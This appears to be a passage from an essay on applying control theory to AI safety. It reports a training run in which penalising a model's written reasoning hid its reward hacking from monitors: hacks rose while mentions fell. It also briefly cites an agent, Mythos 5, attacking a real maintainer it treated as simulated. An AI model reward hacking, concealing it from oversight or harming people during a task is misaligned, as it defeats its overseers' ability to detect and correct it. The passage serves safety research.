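Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers use this text as a sensor, for example to detect reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward through a shortcut instead of doing the intended task. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) report that a penalty for such shortcuts at Google was accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well.

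The detailed figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes. They concern a small training run that was not part of any production model:

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking | Up 26% |
| Words associated with reward hacking | Down 61% |
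| Share of reward hacks not mentioned in the reasoning | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

A developer who counted only the words would have concluded that reward hacking was falling. If the features of the solutions are a good measure of reward hacking, the number of words per hack fell to 31 per cent of its original value (0.39/1.26). In control terms, the sensor's gain fell by a factor of 3.2, well beyond the factor of two that the Air Force's margin allows.

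Gradient descent can cause this without any intention to hide anything. Let h be the rate of shortcuts and g the share that the reasoning mentions, both starting at 1. Suppose the penalty is gh and shortcuts bring a reward of 0.5h. If training adjusts both quantities equally fast to reduce the penalty minus the reward, then

dh/dt = 0.5 − g
dg/dt = −h

| Time | Shortcuts h | Share mentioned g | Reading gh |
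|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| 1.10 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

The reading falls to zero, while the rate of shortcuts dips slightly and then returns to its initial value. If g stayed at 1, the same penalty would eliminate shortcuts by time 2.

Control engineers can include limited sensor drift in the uncertainty set. But here the drift depends on the controller's own objective, and g can fall to zero. The loop then has no feedback, and no controller can be robust to the complete loss of its only measurement.

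This is a difference of kind as long as developers train on the reading, but they can choose not to. In a comparable run after Google had removed the reasoning from view, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This supports the explanation that the penalty caused the decline, although one small run and one comparison do not show how large the effect would be elsewhere. Dragan and Popa cite the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Even if developers don't train on the reading, repeatedly using it to choose between models may restore some of the pressure on it.

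### The case for formal control theory

Perrier argues that AI researchers should adopt formal control theory even for systems that are hard to describe exactly. His "alignment control stack" divides an AI system and its surroundings into ten layers, from hardware to society, and lists what people can measure and adjust in each. For example, a guarantee about a model's outputs would have to cover the randomness in those outputs and the errors that training leaves in the weights. The stack helps developers state their assumptions about each of these separately, but the assumptions could still be wrong.

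Ullrich and colleagues propose a new discipline called data control. It would define stability, robustness and sensitivity in general terms and then specify them for different classes of AI system, as control engineers did for different classes of plant. They concede that existing methods transfer only to a limited extent, partly because control systems influence their environment, whereas AI systems are mostly exposed to theirs. This reason is weaker for AI agents, as the attack on the software project shows. Ullrich and colleagues cite predictive safety filters as evidence that control methods already help make some AI systems safe.

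The case for adoption is strongest for systems with a measurable state and known limits, such as vehicles and robots. For language models, both papers offer a research programme more than a method developers could use now.

### A driver and an engineer

Bernat, Chen and colleagues suggest in *The driver and the engineer* that reinforcement learning and robust control could divide work as a motor racing team does. Reinforcement learning would be the driver, who controls the car, and robust control would be the engineer, who designs it and diagnoses its faults.

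Their example is a plant with two states and one input:

x₁⁺ = (1 + α)x₁ + u + w₁
x₂⁺ = x₂ + u + w₂

If α is zero, the input moves both states by the same amount, so no controller can affect the difference between them. If α is large, the first state is very unstable. At α = 0.02 and α = 8, even the best controller has a cost about ten times as high as at α = 0.6.

Bernat and colleagues tried two learning methods on this plant. One adjusted the controller directly, and the other first estimated the plant's equations. Given enough data, both came close to the lowest possible cost. Only the second provided information that could explain why that minimum was so high at α = 0.02 and α = 8. Without that explanation, an engineer might keep changing the algorithm when the plant needs another actuator.

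When α was 0.02 and there was little data, the controllers that seemed best on the estimated plant were often unstable on the real one.

For an AI agent, the engineer's job includes deciding which networks, files and accounts the agent can reach. UK AISI now stresses that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. This approach avoids much of the difficulty of modelling a neural network because it relies on limits outside the model. But those limits depend on software that may have its own flaws, and a useful agent needs some access to the outside world.

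### Doubts about optimisation

Recht, in *At least it's an ethos?*, criticises both fields for relying on optimisation. Some AI enthusiasts treat optimal control as a universal model of decision-making that needs only the right cost function and correct belief updates. But exact solutions are infeasible for problems with many steps. When measurements are uncertain, the problem is at best PSPACE-complete, which makes it at least as hard as every problem in NP, and at worst no algorithm can solve it. A system that people describe as an optimiser is therefore not solving the problem they wrote down, and Recht calls what it does instead "anyone's guess".

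Control theorists fall back on problems they can solve, especially the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR). LQR loses its robustness when the controller has to estimate the state. Robust control adds computational and conceptual difficulty. Recht accepts optimisation as a convenient way to tune many gains at once, but not as the foundation of an engineering philosophy.

These hardness results concern the worst case, and useful approximations may exist, as they do for μ. However, engineers can check an approximation of μ by comparing its upper and lower bounds, while developers of large language models have no similar way to check how close a model is to the best possible behaviour. Recht also argues that anything that matters has to appear in the objective, the constraints or the solution method. This is harder to rebut, and Google's penalty shows what can happen when the objective contains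 only a proxy for what matters.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In their 2024 proposal for guaranteed safe AI, Dalrymple and colleagues called for a kind of proof that could cover situations no test has reached. If such a proof held for every output the network could produce, it would hold whether or not the network detected that it was being tested, and it would not depend on the network's written reasoning.

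The guarantee depends entirely on its model of the world and its specification of safety. If the world model treated the maintainer as simulated, as Mythos 5 did, an attack on a real person could have a valid proof of safety. Robust control guarantees have the same limitation, but it is more serious for a general assistant because nobody has equations describing the people it deals with.

Perrier makes a narrower criticism of proposals that rely only on deductive verification. He expects bounds that hold with high probability to be more practical than absolute guarantees for language models, whose outputs are random. The 2024 proposal also accepts bounds on probability, so the two positions are close on this point.

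Recht's objection about computation applies less directly, because checking that one action satisfies a rule can be much easier than finding the best action. A tube planner for a robot arm already makes such checks with a model of the arm and a list of forbidden positions. Developers of an assistant that negotiates with strangers or writes software for them would first have to produce a world model that predicts how those people respond and a definition of harm that they accept.
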